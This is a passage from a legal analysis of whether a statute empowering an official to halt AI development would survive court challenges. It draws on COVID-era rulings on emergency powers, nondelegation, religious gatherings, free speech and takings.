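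Courts normally prefer a reasonable reading that keeps a statute constitutional, and Viviano accused his colleagues of ignoring that rule. Markman thought no such reading existed. The legislature had made one harder to find by adding that the act "shall be broadly construed". A drafter might put a similar sentence in a halt statute to protect it from the narrow reading that defeated the CDC, but that sentence would also make it harder for a sympathetic judge to save the statute by limiting its scope.

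The majority read the act broadly, then asked whether the legislature could lawfully grant so much power. Michigan's constitution forbids one branch of government from exercising another's powers. The legislature may leave decisions to the governor if it sets adequate standards, and the majority held that those standards must be more precise the more subjects the power covers and the longer it lasts.

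The 1945 act gave the governor very broad power. Protecting "life and property" covers a large part of the police power, a state's general authority to regulate for the public's health, safety and welfare. Whitmer had used the act to confine residents to their homes, close schools, churches and restaurants, and ban boating, golf and the sale of carpet and paint. The act also set no time limit, so the power lasted until she chose to end it.

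The majority found only two standards limiting the governor's power, "reasonable" and "necessary". It thought "reasonable" added nothing, since courts already assume that no legislature authorizes unreasonable orders. "Necessary" added little because the goal was so wide. For example, driving always carries some risk to life, so a governor could find it necessary to ban driving.

Markman thought "necessary" could be a strong enough limit in some laws. He contrasted the 1945 act with the drug law in *Touby v. United States* (1991), which let the attorney general temporarily ban a drug when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The attorney general had to consider the drug's history of abuse, the extent of that abuse and the risk to public health, give 30 days' notice, and take account of the health secretary's comments. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law.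 *Touby* is a helpful precedent for a halt statute because it also concerned an official's power to urgently stop a particular dangerous product for a limited time.

The majority struck down the entire 1945 act, reasoning that little would remain without the power to protect life and property, though the text would still have included the power to bring an emergency under control.

### The dissent

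Chief Justice McCormack, joined by Justices Bernstein and Cavanagh, wrote that the majority had invented a new rule for an emotionally charged case. Michigan's courts had previously accepted standards as loose as "good cause" and "necessity", and had rejected a delegation only when the legislature provided no standard.

McCormack also thought the 1945 act contained more than two standards. An order had to protect life and property or help control the emergency, and the governor could act only when public safety was in danger. Given the range of possible emergencies, she found it "difficult to see" how the legislature could have been more specific.

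McCormack is right that Markman treated the purposes of other vague statutes as part of the standard when he explained why the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld them, but did not do the same for the 1945 act. Still, counting the act's purposes helps less than she suggests, because most legislation aims to protect life or property in some way. She insisted that a delegation with some standard could still be unconstitutional without giving an example, so she did not answer Markman's best question, which was what act would be invalid if this one was valid.

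She argued, more practically, that courts could review Whitmer's decisions individually. A challenger could argue that the emergency had ended, or that a particular order was unnecessary. Courts might then have struck down a ban on selling paint but upheld a limit on crowded rooms. This would have been more careful than striking down the act, but the act's wording made it harder. It authorized orders that the governor "considers necessary", so a judge might have had to accept the governor's opinion. Order-by-order review works better when the statute requires the official to write down findings that a court can check.

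### Repeal and the switch to the health code

The opinion answered a federal judge's questions and did not itself cancel any orders. ICLE (2020), a Michigan institute that trains lawyers, wrote that the decision had "no immediate legal effect". Within two weeks, however, the court declared that the governor's orders had "no continuing legal effect", as Page-Gourley (2020) reported in *Michigan Supreme Court*.

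A citizens' group had begun collecting signatures to repeal the 1945 act before the ruling. The legislature adopted the group's proposal in July 2021, and the governor could not veto it because it was a citizens' initiative. With the act repealed, a later court could not revive it by overruling the 2020 decision.

Whitmer had already moved to another statute. On the day of the ruling, she called it "deeply disappointing" and said that many of her measures would continue (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2023). Within days, the state health director issued rules on masks and gatherings under Michigan's Public Health Code. If the director determined that control of an epidemic was "necessary to protect the public health", the code allowed orders to "prohibit the gathering of people for any purpose" and establish procedures for keeping essential health services running and health laws enforced.

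T & V Associates, a catering company with a banquet hall, challenged a March 2021 order that limited gatherings at food-service businesses to half their normal seating or 100 people, whichever was less, and closed indoor dining from 11 p.m. to 4 a.m. In June 2023 the Court of Appeals held 2–1 that this part of the health code was unconstitutional too. Michigan Public's *Appeals court* (2023) quotes the majority's objection that the director's measures did not have to "be designed to end or even to control the epidemic". The power was narrower than the one in the 1945 act, since it applied only in epidemics, but the code gave the director even less guidance about what her procedures should achieve.

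The Michigan Supreme Court vacated that Court of Appeals ruling in *T & V Associates v Director of Health and Human Services* (2024), without deciding whether the health code was constitutional. It held that the case was moot, meaning that a decision would no longer affect anyone. The order had expired more than three years earlier, and the company had closed its banquet hall. The justices thought a similar order unlikely, partly because the legislature had amended the provision in 2022.

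Viviano dissented, joined by Bernstein, who had voted to uphold the 1945 act. Viviano objected that the amendment dealt only with visits to people in health-care facilities and left the director's power over restaurants "virtually unchanged". The majority admitted that he was right about the text but thought the amendment's extra instructions might still affect the constitutional question.

Lower courts have followed the order on mootness. In *Moore Murphy Hospitality, LLC v Health Department of Northwest Michigan* (2025), the Michigan Court of Appeals dismissed as moot a barbecue restaurant's challenge to a parallel power of local health departments. According to MIRS's *Appeals Panel* (2025), Judge Swartzle would have addressed the constitutional claims, but he expected the Supreme Court to vacate any ruling on them. The Mackinac Center's *Michigan Supreme Court Punts on Abuse of Emergency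 Powers* objects that officials could issue the same orders again tomorrow. The center is not neutral, since its legal foundation represented the challengers in 2020, but no binding ruling now prevents officials from reissuing the orders.

A short AI halt could also expire before an appeals court rules on it, which could make the case moot. If the developer still wanted to release the model and the official could renew the halt, the developer would have a better argument against mootness than a closed banquet hall.

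### Why Kentucky's governor won

Six weeks after the Michigan ruling, a speedway, a café and a child-care center, joined by the state's attorney general, lost a similar challenge in Kentucky. Justice Hughes (2020) wrote for a unanimous Kentucky Supreme Court in *Beshear v. Acree* that the state's emergency statutes were a lawful delegation "with sufficient standards and procedural safeguards".

Kentucky's constitution is part of the explanation. The state's part-time legislature cannot call itself into session, and the constitution lets the governor summon it on extraordinary occasions but does not require him to. From this the court inferred that emergency powers belong primarily to the governor, at least at first, so it was less worried about the legislature giving them away. Michigan's legislature sits throughout the year, and Whitmer's lawyers had not claimed she had any emergency power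 of her own.

Kentucky's legislature had also supported its governor. In March 2020 it passed a law recognizing the emergency and directing him to declare in writing when it was over. If he had not done this by the start of the next regular session, the legislature could decide for itself whether the emergency had ended. Michigan's legislature had refused to extend the emergency past April, and the 1945 act gave it no say.

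The wording of the statutes explains less of the difference between the Kentucky and Michigan rulings. Kentucky's list of hazards specifically included biological ones, and orders took effect only when officials filed a copy with a legislative body. But Kentucky's governor also had a general power to do what public safety required, and Michigan's act had its own list of sample measures, such as curfews and traffic control. Kentucky's statutes might well have had trouble passing Markman's test. State courts interpret their own constitutions, so a law halting AI development may be upheld in one state and struck down in another.

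The Kentucky court did roughly what McCormack had proposed and reviewed the contested restrictions individually. It found only one unconstitutional, a distancing rule for entertainment venues that had originally made no exception for people who lived together. In 2021 the legislature passed a law, over the governor's veto, that ended most emergency orders after 30 days unless legislators extended them. The Kentucky Supreme Court allowed the law to take effect that August.

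### The federal test

Under federal law, a statute that delegates power to the executive must include an intelligible principle to guide its use. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this test in 1928 and has struck down only two statutes for failing it, both in 1935. One let the president ban certain oil shipments, with no standard for when to do so. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for almost any industry.

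Since then the Court has accepted standards as loose as the "public interest". Markman replied that context had narrowed those standards. For example, a commission that licensed radio stations in the public interest had to consider the quality of radio service, not the public's welfare in general. Both sides in Michigan also cited *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), in which the Court upheld an air pollution law. The Court wrote that Congress must give "substantial guidance" on air standards that affect the whole national economy, but it did not require Congress to say exactly how much pollution was too much.

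Several justices have wanted a stricter test. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a law that let the attorney general decide how registration duties applied to sex offenders convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld it 5–3. Justice Kagan, writing for four of the five, read the law as requiring the attorney general to register these offenders as soon as feasible, which left him only temporary discretion over practical matters. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote without joining her opinion and said he was willing to reconsider the test in a future case.

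Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. He would allow Congress to make the policy decisions and leave the executive to "fill up the details". He would also let Congress make a rule depend on facts the executive finds, or give the executive non-legislative tasks. Viviano thought Michigan's 1945 act failed this test completely, because it let the governor make the policy herself.

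In his concurrence in the OSHA case, Gorsuch wrote that the nondelegation and major questions doctrines are both meant to keep important decisions with elected legislators, but that the nondelegation doctrine applies even when Congress clearly intended to grant the power. He therefore doubted that OSHA could have won even if its reading of the statute had been correct.

The challengers in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) asked the Court to enforce the nondelegation doctrine more strictly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress told the FCC to raise what was "sufficient" for the program without setting a rate or a total, and the challengers argued that this amounted to an unlimited power to tax.

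The Court upheld the program 6–3. Kagan, for the majority, held that Congress must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. She read "sufficient" as both a minimum and a maximum, since the FCC could not collect more than the program needed. The statute also identified who should benefit and what kinds of service the FCC could subsidize. The majority declined to require a numerical cap, partly because Congress could set one so high that it limited nothing.

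Gorsuch dissented with Thomas and Alito. He thought Congress had to set a tax's rate, or at least a ceiling. He also still wanted to replace the intelligible-principle test with the approach from his *Gundy* dissent. His tax argument would not apply to a halt statute, which raises no money, but the *Gundy* approach would. Roberts had joined Gorsuch in *Gundy* but voted with the majority this time, so the test seems unlikely to change soon.

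### Three ways to write a trigger

A legislature writing a halt statute has to describe a danger that may not exist yet. If it defines the danger precisely, the official has little room for abuse but may be powerless in the emergency that actually comes. If it writes loosely, she can respond to almost anything, but a developer can argue that the legislature has given away its power to make law. Three invented clauses show the tradeoff:

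- **Open clause:** "The Secretary may take any measure she considers necessary when artificial intelligence endangers the public."
- **Findings clause:** "The Secretary may order a developer to stop training, deploying or internally using a named model for up to 60 days. She must first find in writing, from tests or actual incidents, that the model is likely to help cause mass deaths or escape its developer's control, and that no lighter measure would prevent this."
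- **Numerical clause:** "The Secretary shall halt for 60 days any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that scores at least 80% on a named test of knowledge about biological weapons."

| Clause | Michigan's 2020 test | Federal test after *Consumers' Research* | Gorsuch's approach | Risk of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | At serious risk | Might survive if read narrowly | Probably invalid | Low |
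| Findings | Probably valid | Very likely valid | Probably valid | Moderate |
| Numerical | Very likely valid | Very likely valid | Very likely valid | High |

The open clause is narrower than Michigan's 1945 act in one way, since it covers a single technology, and Markman accepted that weak standards might be enough for a narrower power. But the clause has no time limit, and "any measure" could reach every hospital and bank that uses AI. A federal judge might save it by reading it to allow only modest measures. The government would then face the CDC's problem. The statute would be valid, but it might not cover the Secretary's order, because a clause that never mentions stopping development may not clearly authorize an industry-wide halt.

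Like the drug law in *Touby*, the findings clause limits the subject, the measures and the duration, and it gives a court specific findings to review. The word "likely" leaves room for judgment, but under *Whitman* Congress probably need not attach a percentage to it. Gorsuch might ask whether deciding what counts as "likely" is a policy choice. The government could answer that Congress has identified the danger and chosen the response, leaving the Secretary to find the facts.

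The clause's weakness is that it names only two dangers. A model that repeatedly breaks into banks might cause enormous damage without killing anyone or escaping its developer's control. The legislature could add "or a danger of comparable severity", which would cover the break-ins if the losses were great enough. A court might read that phrase in light of the two named dangers, much as the Supreme Court read the CDC's statute. That reading would help the clause survive a nondelegation challenge, but it would also limit how broadly the Secretary could apply it.

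The numerical clause leaves the Secretary almost no discretion, so it should pass all three tests. It is also the clause most likely to become outdated. A developer might build an equally dangerous model with slightly less computing power, or one that does poorly in biology but excels at attacking power grids. The clause could also force the Secretary to halt a medical research model kept in a secure laboratory that poses little danger.

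A statute could use a computing threshold to require testing, which is less drastic than a halt. The Secretary could halt a model of any size, but only after making the written findings. The legislature could let her update the threshold by rule as training methods improve, provided it told her what the threshold was for and which evidence to consider. Such updates come close to what Gorsuch means by "filling up the details." An outdated threshold would delay a test, but the Secretary could still halt the model.

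## Limits on worship and the decline of judicial deference

Churches and synagogues argued at the Supreme Court that attendance limits violated the First Amendment, which protects the free exercise of religion. Unlike the Michigan challengers, who won by arguing that the governor had too much power, they did not dispute that a governor could restrict gatherings. The Court rejected their challenges in May and July 2020. By April 2021 it had repeatedly ruled for worshippers and adopted a rule that made most such limits hard to defend.

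### The smallpox precedent

The obvious precedent was *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak, the Cambridge board of health required residents to get vaccinated, using a power that state law expressly gave it. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused, faced a $5 penalty, and claimed that the requirement violated his liberty under the Fourteenth Amendment. The Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2. Justice Harlan wrote that liberty does not free a person from restraint "at all times and in all circumstances". *Federalism's Fallacy at the Forefront of Public Health Law* connects this passage with the principle that one person's liberty stops where it may directly harm others. Under *Jacobson*, a court should strike down a health measure only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly invaded constitutional rights.

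Most courts that upheld COVID orders relied on *Jacobson*, according to the Federalist Society's *Is Rational Basis the Appropriate Test to Apply*. They disagreed on what it meant. *Police Power in the Time of COVID 19* (2023), a survey of challenges to state orders, identifies three approaches. The Fifth Circuit took one of the broadest, reasoning that a state may reasonably restrict any constitutional right during an epidemic, and on that basis let Texas suspend most abortions.

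*Jacobson* is weak support for such a broad principle. The penalty was small, the claim did not involve religion, and in 1905 the Supreme Court had not yet applied the First Amendment to the states or developed strict scrutiny. But in early 2020 churches also faced *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), under which a neutral law that applies to everyone needs only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, even if it burdens religion. A church therefore had to show that the state had treated it worse than others, and courts had to decide whom to compare it with.

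### Five cases in eleven months

California limited worship services to 25% of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. On 29 May 2020, in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, the Court refused 5–4 to block the limit. Chief Justice Roberts, writing only for himself, compared services with concerts, lectures and films, where people also sit close together for a long time. California had restricted those at least as severely. He added that the Constitution leaves public health mainly to elected state officials, and that judges should be especially reluctant to intervene early in a lawsuit while officials are still responding to changing facts. Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, compared churches with offices, supermarkets, restaurants and hair salons, which had no 25% cap.

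*The Essential Free Exercise Clause* (Blackman, 2021) reports that more than a hundred judges relied on Roberts's short opinion over the next six months, in all kinds of disputes.

Nevada's limits were harder to defend. The state capped services at 50 people regardless of the building's size, but let casinos fill to half their capacity. A rural church, Calvary Chapel Dayton Valley, wanted to admit about 90 people, half of what its building could hold. Gamblers also spend hours together indoors, so the church had a good argument even on Roberts's comparison. On 24 July the Court refused, 5–4, to block the cap, and the majority gave no reasons. Kavanaugh wrote in dissent that a state that favors some activities must explain why it excludes worship. Justice Alito accepted that officials may need to impose broad rules at the start of an emergency, but thought courts should expect more careful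 ones as the evidence improves.

New York's governor set stricter limits that autumn, allowing only 10 people at a service in areas he marked "red" because of rising infections, and 25 in "orange" areas. Businesses he considered essential, including acupuncturists and campgrounds, had no limit in red areas, and neither did most nonessential businesses in orange areas. The Catholic diocese of Brooklyn and Agudath Israel, an Orthodox Jewish organization, sued. On 25 November, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court blocked the limits 5–4.

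The unsigned majority opinion applied strict scrutiny because New York had treated worship worse than some secular businesses. The majority agreed that stopping the virus was a compelling interest but found that the limits were not narrowly tailored. Nobody had traced an outbreak to the applicants' services, and the state could have tied attendance to the size of the building, since some of the churches could seat over 1,000 people. The majority wrote that "even in a pandemic, the Constitution cannot be put away and forgotten." Roberts dissented because the governor had already eased the restrictions on these congregations, but he admitted that limits of 10 and 25 people seemed "unduly restrictive". Justice Sotomayor objected that New York had treated churches better than theaters and concert halls, which it had closed completely.

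The South Bay church returned to the Court in the winter, when California had banned all indoor services in the counties with the most infections, which covered most of the state. On 5 February 2021 the Court lifted the ban 6–3 but kept a 25% capacity limit and a ban on indoor singing. This time Roberts voted with the church. He still thought judges owed officials considerable deference, but he doubted that the state had used any expertise in deciding that nobody could worship safely in even the largest cathedral. Justice Kagan replied that the state's experts had explained the particular danger of large groups staying together for long periods, and that judges were not scientists.

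*Tandon v. Newsom*, decided 5–4 on 9 April, concerned a California rule that let no more than three households meet in a private home, which prevented some residents from holding Bible studies. The limit applied equally to book clubs and dinner parties, so Kagan, dissenting, saw no discrimination. The majority instead compared homes with shops, hair salons and restaurants, and said that restrictions trigger strict scrutiny "whenever they treat any comparable secular activity more favorably than religious exercise". Two activities are comparable if they pose similar risks, regardless of why people gather, and a state cannot avoid strict scrutiny by showing that it treated other secular activities just as badly.

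### Why the Court changed its mind

The votes on whether to block each restriction were as follows:

| Case | Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh | Roberts | Ginsburg, then Barrett | Breyer, Sotomayor, Kagan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *South Bay*, May 2020 | Block | Leave | Leave (Ginsburg) | Leave |
| *Calvary Chapel*, July 2020 | Block | Leave | Leave (Ginsburg) | Leave |
| *Diocese*, November 2020 | Block | Leave | Block (Barrett) | Leave |
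| *South Bay II* (indoor ban), February 2021 | Block | Block | Block (Barrett) | Leave |
| *Tandon*, April 2021 | Block | Leave | Block (Barrett) | Leave |

One explanation is that time had passed and officials knew more. *Lessons From Justices' Evolving Approach To COVID Rulings* (Shapiro and Moccia, 2022) describes a Court that deferred to officials while they were struggling to understand the virus and became less tolerant as the pandemic continued. This fits what Alito wrote in July 2020 and how Roberts voted, since he accepted a 25% limit in May 2020 but not a complete ban nine months later.

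It explains little else. Of the eight justices who heard all five cases, only Roberts changed sides, and he did so in a case the church would have won without him. The four dissenters in *South Bay* already thought California's limit unlawful less than three months into the emergency. Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan were still voting to leave restrictions in place almost a year later. The danger had not faded either, since the country was recording several times as many infections a day in November as in May. If better knowledge had driven the change, the majority would probably also have discussed it. Adler, Parmet and colleagues (2024) complain in *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* that the Court neither deferred to health officials nor considered scientific evidence. That is a little unfair to the *Diocese* opinion, which mentioned the lack of outbreaks at the applicants' services, though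 it considered little other evidence.

The change in membership explains the timing much better. Justice Ginsburg died in September 2020, and Justice Barrett took her seat in late October, four weeks before the *Diocese* ruling. Barrett's vote turned a 5–4 majority for the states into a 5–4 majority for the churches. New York's limits were tighter than California's had been, so Ginsburg might have voted against them too, though the three justices who usually agreed with her did not.

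The rule on comparing religious with secular activity matters more for how far the change reached. Kavanaugh had set out most of it in his *Calvary Chapel* dissent, when the churches were still losing, and it became law once it had a fifth vote. It has also outlasted the emergency. Adler and colleagues describe how opponents of school vaccination now use *Tandon* to argue that a state which exempts children for medical reasons must also exempt them for religious ones. A federal court in Mississippi accepted this argument in 2023, but a federal appeals court rejected it for Connecticut the same year, finding that the two kinds of exemption were not comparable. Perversely, the rule puts a state that closes nearly everything on safer legal ground than one that carefully reopens the businesses it thinks least risky.

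### What happened in the lower courts

The Supreme Court heard only a tiny share of the litigation. In *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts*, Mok and Posner (2022) examined federal rulings on nonreligious civil-liberties claims from early 2020 to 27 January 2022 and found that governments lost 14.2% of them. An earlier version of the study, which Posner summarized on his website, covered rulings up to June 2021 and found a similar rate, 13.7%. Republican appointees were more likely to side with challengers over gun and property rights, and Democratic appointees over abortion.

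Religious claims succeeded more often and divided judges more sharply. Rothschild (2022) surveyed federal rulings on limits to religious gatherings and found that no judge appointed by a Democratic president had sided with the religious plaintiffs, compared with 66% of Republican appointees and 82% of Trump appointees. The sample was small and the judges were not all reviewing the same restrictions, but differences between the restrictions can't easily explain so wide a gap.

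In *During covid, judges' partisan splits become clear*, Posner and Mok (2021) combined 38 of Rothschild's cases with more than 150 they had collected. Religious challengers won 37.4% of the time and others 12.7%. Courts struck down orders in 30.4% of cases from the spring of 2020 but only 10.8% of later ones. If judges generally become less deferential as an emergency continues, the later rate should be higher. The comparison is imperfect because the earliest orders were often the most drastic and officials learned to write better ones. Still, it doesn't support the idea that deference declined steadily everywhere. The Supreme Court became stricter about limits on worship, while governments kept winning most other cases.

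Later studies cover more cases but address narrower questions. Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that Michelle Mello, David Jiang and Wendy Parmet reviewed state and federal decisions from March 2020 to March 2023 and found 112 successful lawsuits among more than 1,000. Most of the successful suits were based on religious liberty or on the claim that officials had exceeded their legal authority. The researchers analyzed only the successes, so their study cannot show why the other challengers lost.

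Federal agencies seem to have done much worse in court than state governments. LeClercq (2023) collected challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act from the first two years of the pandemic and found that judges had invalidated the agency's action in over half of them. This sample differs from Mok and Posner's in too many ways for a precise comparison with their 14.2%, but the gap is consistent with the rulings on evictions and workplace vaccination, where the weak point in the government's case was its authority to act.

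None of these studies can fully separate judges' politics from the facts of the cases they heard. *Political ideology and judicial administration* (Chilton, Cotropia and colleagues, 2025) came closer by studying how chief judges ran their courthouses between March 2020 and July 2021, and by comparing districts within the same state. Politics evidently influenced how these judges handled the virus, though not always in the expected direction. Republican appointees were less likely to require masks but more likely to suspend in-person trials, and the study found no consistent effect on whether courthouses closed.

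### Should courts relax their review in an emergency?

Mok and Posner concluded that courts should defer more. Judges lack expertise in disease control, and in Mok and Posner's view the partisan pattern shows that judges cannot be trusted to second-guess the experts. They also thought some judges demanded impossible precision. For example, a federal court in Pennsylvania faulted a closure order because a store like Walmart could keep selling furniture alongside its food while furniture shops had to close. Avoiding every such anomaly would take separate rules for thousands of businesses.

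The law professors Lindsay Wiley and Stephen Vladeck had argued against special deference in 2020. An emergency may last for years, as this one did, so suspending ordinary review until it ends could suspend rights for just as long. Ordinary review already takes the danger into account, because a deadly epidemic gives the government a stronger interest in acting. And courts may be the only institution able to stop officials who use a crisis as a pretext. The Texas abortion ruling supports their argument, since judges who can choose when to defer will be tempted to do so for the orders they like. *Shifting Standards of Judicial Review During the Coronavirus Pandemic* describes how some courts loosened their review of limits on abortion while others tightened it for limits on worship during the same pandemic.

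In *Emergency Relief During Emergencies* (2022), a reply to Mok and Posner, Vladeck later refined this position. He pointed out that they had left out the religion cases, which made up most of the Supreme Court's interventions, and that all the Court's rulings on COVID health policies up to then had come on emergency applications. He argued that courts should give officials no extra deference on whether a policy is lawful, but should take seriously their account of the harm that blocking it immediately would cause. On this view, a judge who thinks an order is probably unlawful might still leave it in force while the case continues. Vladeck also criticized the Court for announcing a new rule in *Tandon*, because the Court is supposed to issue emergency injunctions only to protect rights that are already "indisputably clear".

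His approach is sounder than general deference because it leaves the law unchanged. But a court that leaves a short order in force during the lawsuit may, in effect, have decided the case for the government. Vladeck thought the eviction ban could have continued for months or years this way. A landlord may recover the rent later, but a congregation cannot get back a missed Easter service. *Tandon* is also a weaker example than it looks, because he places the ruling in the middle of the Delta variant surge, which came several months later, that summer.

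A clearer statute would not have helped the governors, because the courts decided these cases on constitutional rights. New York's ten-person limit would have failed even if the legislature had enacted it, but a milder limit could survive, as California's 25% cap did in February 2021. Requiring written findings might help indirectly, and Mello and her coauthors advise officials to state their evidence before anyone sues.

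### Whether an AI halt would restrict speech

An AI developer is more likely to claim free speech than free exercise of religion. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis by two researchers at AI-safety organizations, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to another person. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. A developer might do better to argue that its customers speak through the model, since Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with one. An order to stop a training run restricts speech less directly than an order that forbids publishing research,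 because engineers can still publish and debate their methods.

The standard of review would depend on how a court classified the halt. A ban on publication in advance is a prior restraint, which the government can rarely justify without showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium on development would come close to a prior restraint if the First Amendment covers AI, and they consider a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review much safer. If a court did not treat the halt as a prior restraint, it might still apply strict scrutiny to a halt aimed at what a model writes, such as instructions for a biological weapon. A halt aimed at what a model does, such as breaking into computer systems, would probably face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial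 connection to an important interest. Courts have often upheld restrictions on software under that lower standard. Preventing mass deaths should be a strong enough purpose under either test, so the parties would mainly argue about how well the order fit the danger. If the government halted one company's model and spared a rival's that was just as dangerous, it would have trouble explaining the difference, as California did with its hair salons.

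## Why businesses closed by COVID orders were rarely compensated

An owner who gets a closure order struck down can reopen, but the ruling does not replace the income he lost while closed. To recover that income from the government, he usually has to prove that the order was a taking, for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. The Supreme Court has said this rule is meant to stop the government from making a few people bear a burden that the whole public should share. Many owners of gyms, bars and bowling alleys believed the 2020 closure orders did this to them. Nearly all who sued lost, because the tests for a taking are hard to meet when the government restricts a business temporarily without occupying its property.

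### The tests for a taking

Courts are strictest when the government occupies or seizes property, or makes the owner let other people in. The government must then pay the owner, however good its reasons. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that required farms to admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that the rule was a taking, even though the access was part-time, because it appropriated the farms' right to exclude people. Movable goods are protected too. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the share of their crop that they were made to hand over. It accepted that a ban on selling the same raisins might have cost the growers just as much without being a physical taking.

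A rule that only limits how an owner uses his property is much less likely to be a taking. One exception is a rule that destroys all the property's economic value. David Lucas bought two beachfront lots in South Carolina for $975,000, and two years later the state banned him from building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that such a total loss requires compensation unless property or nuisance law already prohibited the use.

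Courts judge most other restrictions by a balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much the restriction costs the owner, how much it interferes with the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and what kind of government action it is. In that case, the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it, and the owner lost partly because it could still run the station at a profit. Owners usually lose under this test, and some have lost despite very large drops in value. The Supreme Court had already denied compensation in 1915 to a Los Angeles brickmaker whose land fell in value from about $800,000 to $60,000 when the city banned brickmaking in the area.

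A business that must shut completely earns nothing while the order lasts, but *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) largely prevents owners from treating a temporary closure as a total loss. Planners had frozen building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, and landowners argued that they had suffered a total loss for that period. The Court disagreed, 6–3, holding that a judge must consider the property's whole life and that land regains its value when a ban ends. Courts therefore apply the *Penn Central* test to temporary bans, although the Court thought bans lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Few COVID closures lasted that long.

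### Claims by closed businesses

On 19 March 2020, Pennsylvania's governor closed the premises of every business he did not consider "life-sustaining". The challengers included a golf course, a laundry and the campaign committee of Danny DeVito, a candidate for the state legislature. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected their takings argument and their other claims. It relied on *Tahoe-Sierra*, reasoning that the owners had lost the use of their premises only temporarily, and that protecting lives is a classic use of the state's police power. The court ruled 25 days after the order, so it was predicting that the closure would be short.

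Owners did no better once the length of the closures was known. Columbus, Mississippi, closed a tanning salon as a nonessential business for several weeks in spring 2020. In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022), the Fifth Circuit held that the salon had not lost all economically beneficial use of its property. Judge Ho wrote in a concurrence that the right to earn a living has deep roots in American law, even though current precedent gives it little protection.

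Michigan kept gyms shut for about six months. A gym in Alma persuaded a trial judge to let its claim for compensation proceed, but the state's Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Gym 24/7 Fitness v. State of Michigan* (2022). The court applied the *Penn Central* test and gave great weight to the closure's temporary nature and public-health purpose.

Other claims failed for reasons that had little to do with how much the business lost. A New Jersey kickboxing gym relied partly on a state emergency law that promised payment for property officials took or used in a disaster. In *JWC Fitness v. Murphy* (2021), a state appeals court held that ordering a gym to close is different from taking it for the government's use. In *Skatemore v. Whitmer* (2022), the Sixth Circuit dismissed a suit by Michigan bowling alleys and roller rinks because states are generally immune from claims for money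 in federal court.

These courts followed precedent, but *Tahoe-Sierra* fits a gym less well than it fits land. The owner of an empty lot loses little by waiting, while the owner of a closed gym still owes rent and may lose members to other gyms. An owner who goes bankrupt in the third month gains nothing when the state lifts the order in the sixth. Judges can consider these losses as part of the economic impact under the *Penn Central* test, but they tended to give more weight to the purpose of the orders.

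Courts also had a practical reason for caution. If every closure had been a taking, states would have owed enormous sums just as their tax revenue was falling. Congress instead spread the cost through relief such as the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses and forgave most of the loans. That helped many owners, but another Congress might not choose to do the same.

### North Carolina's different route

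North Carolina's constitution lists "the enjoyment of the fruits of their own labor" among people's basic rights. Business owners there have had more success with this clause than owners elsewhere have had with takings claims.

Ace Speedway, a small racetrack, kept holding races before large crowds after the governor limited outdoor gatherings to 25 people. State health officials closed it as an imminent hazard. The owners claimed that the state had singled them out for publicly criticizing the governor while leaving other venues alone. In August 2024, the North Carolina Supreme Court unanimously allowed them to pursue claims under the fruits-of-labor clause and for selective enforcement. A year later, it also let two suits by bar owners continue. The state had kept their bars closed while allowing other places that served alcohol to reopen.

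Under the clause, the government must meet a stricter test than the federal one for ordinary business restrictions. The restriction must serve a proper purpose, and the means must be reasonable in light of the evidence. An owner can therefore win by showing that the state had no good reason to treat his bar differently from a bar in a restaurant, however much of his property's value he lost. State courts also let people sue directly under the constitution when they have no other adequate remedy, and that rule defeated the state's claim of immunity.

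These rulings awarded no money but let the owners try to prove their allegations. Most state constitutions have no similar clause. Still, the rulings suggest that an AI developer with a weak takings claim might do better in some states by arguing that an order was arbitrary.

### Why landlords had a stronger claim

Landlords had the best federal claim. The CDC's eviction ban made them keep housing tenants who had stopped paying rent, so it resembled the physical access in *Cedar Point* more than a closure. A group of owners sued in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the United States. That court dismissed the case in 2022, but the Federal Circuit, which hears its appeals, revived it 2–1 in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024).

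The landlords had expressly given up any argument under *Penn Central*, so they had to show a physical taking. The government relied on *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), in which the Supreme Court upheld rent control for mobile-home parks. The Court reasoned that the government had not forced anyone onto the park owners' land, because the owners had invited their tenants in. The majority in *Darby* replied that the laws in *Yee* still let owners evict tenants for not paying. It could not see why the right to exclude would protect a farm from an organizer who visits for three hours but not an apartment owner from a tenant who stays for months without paying.

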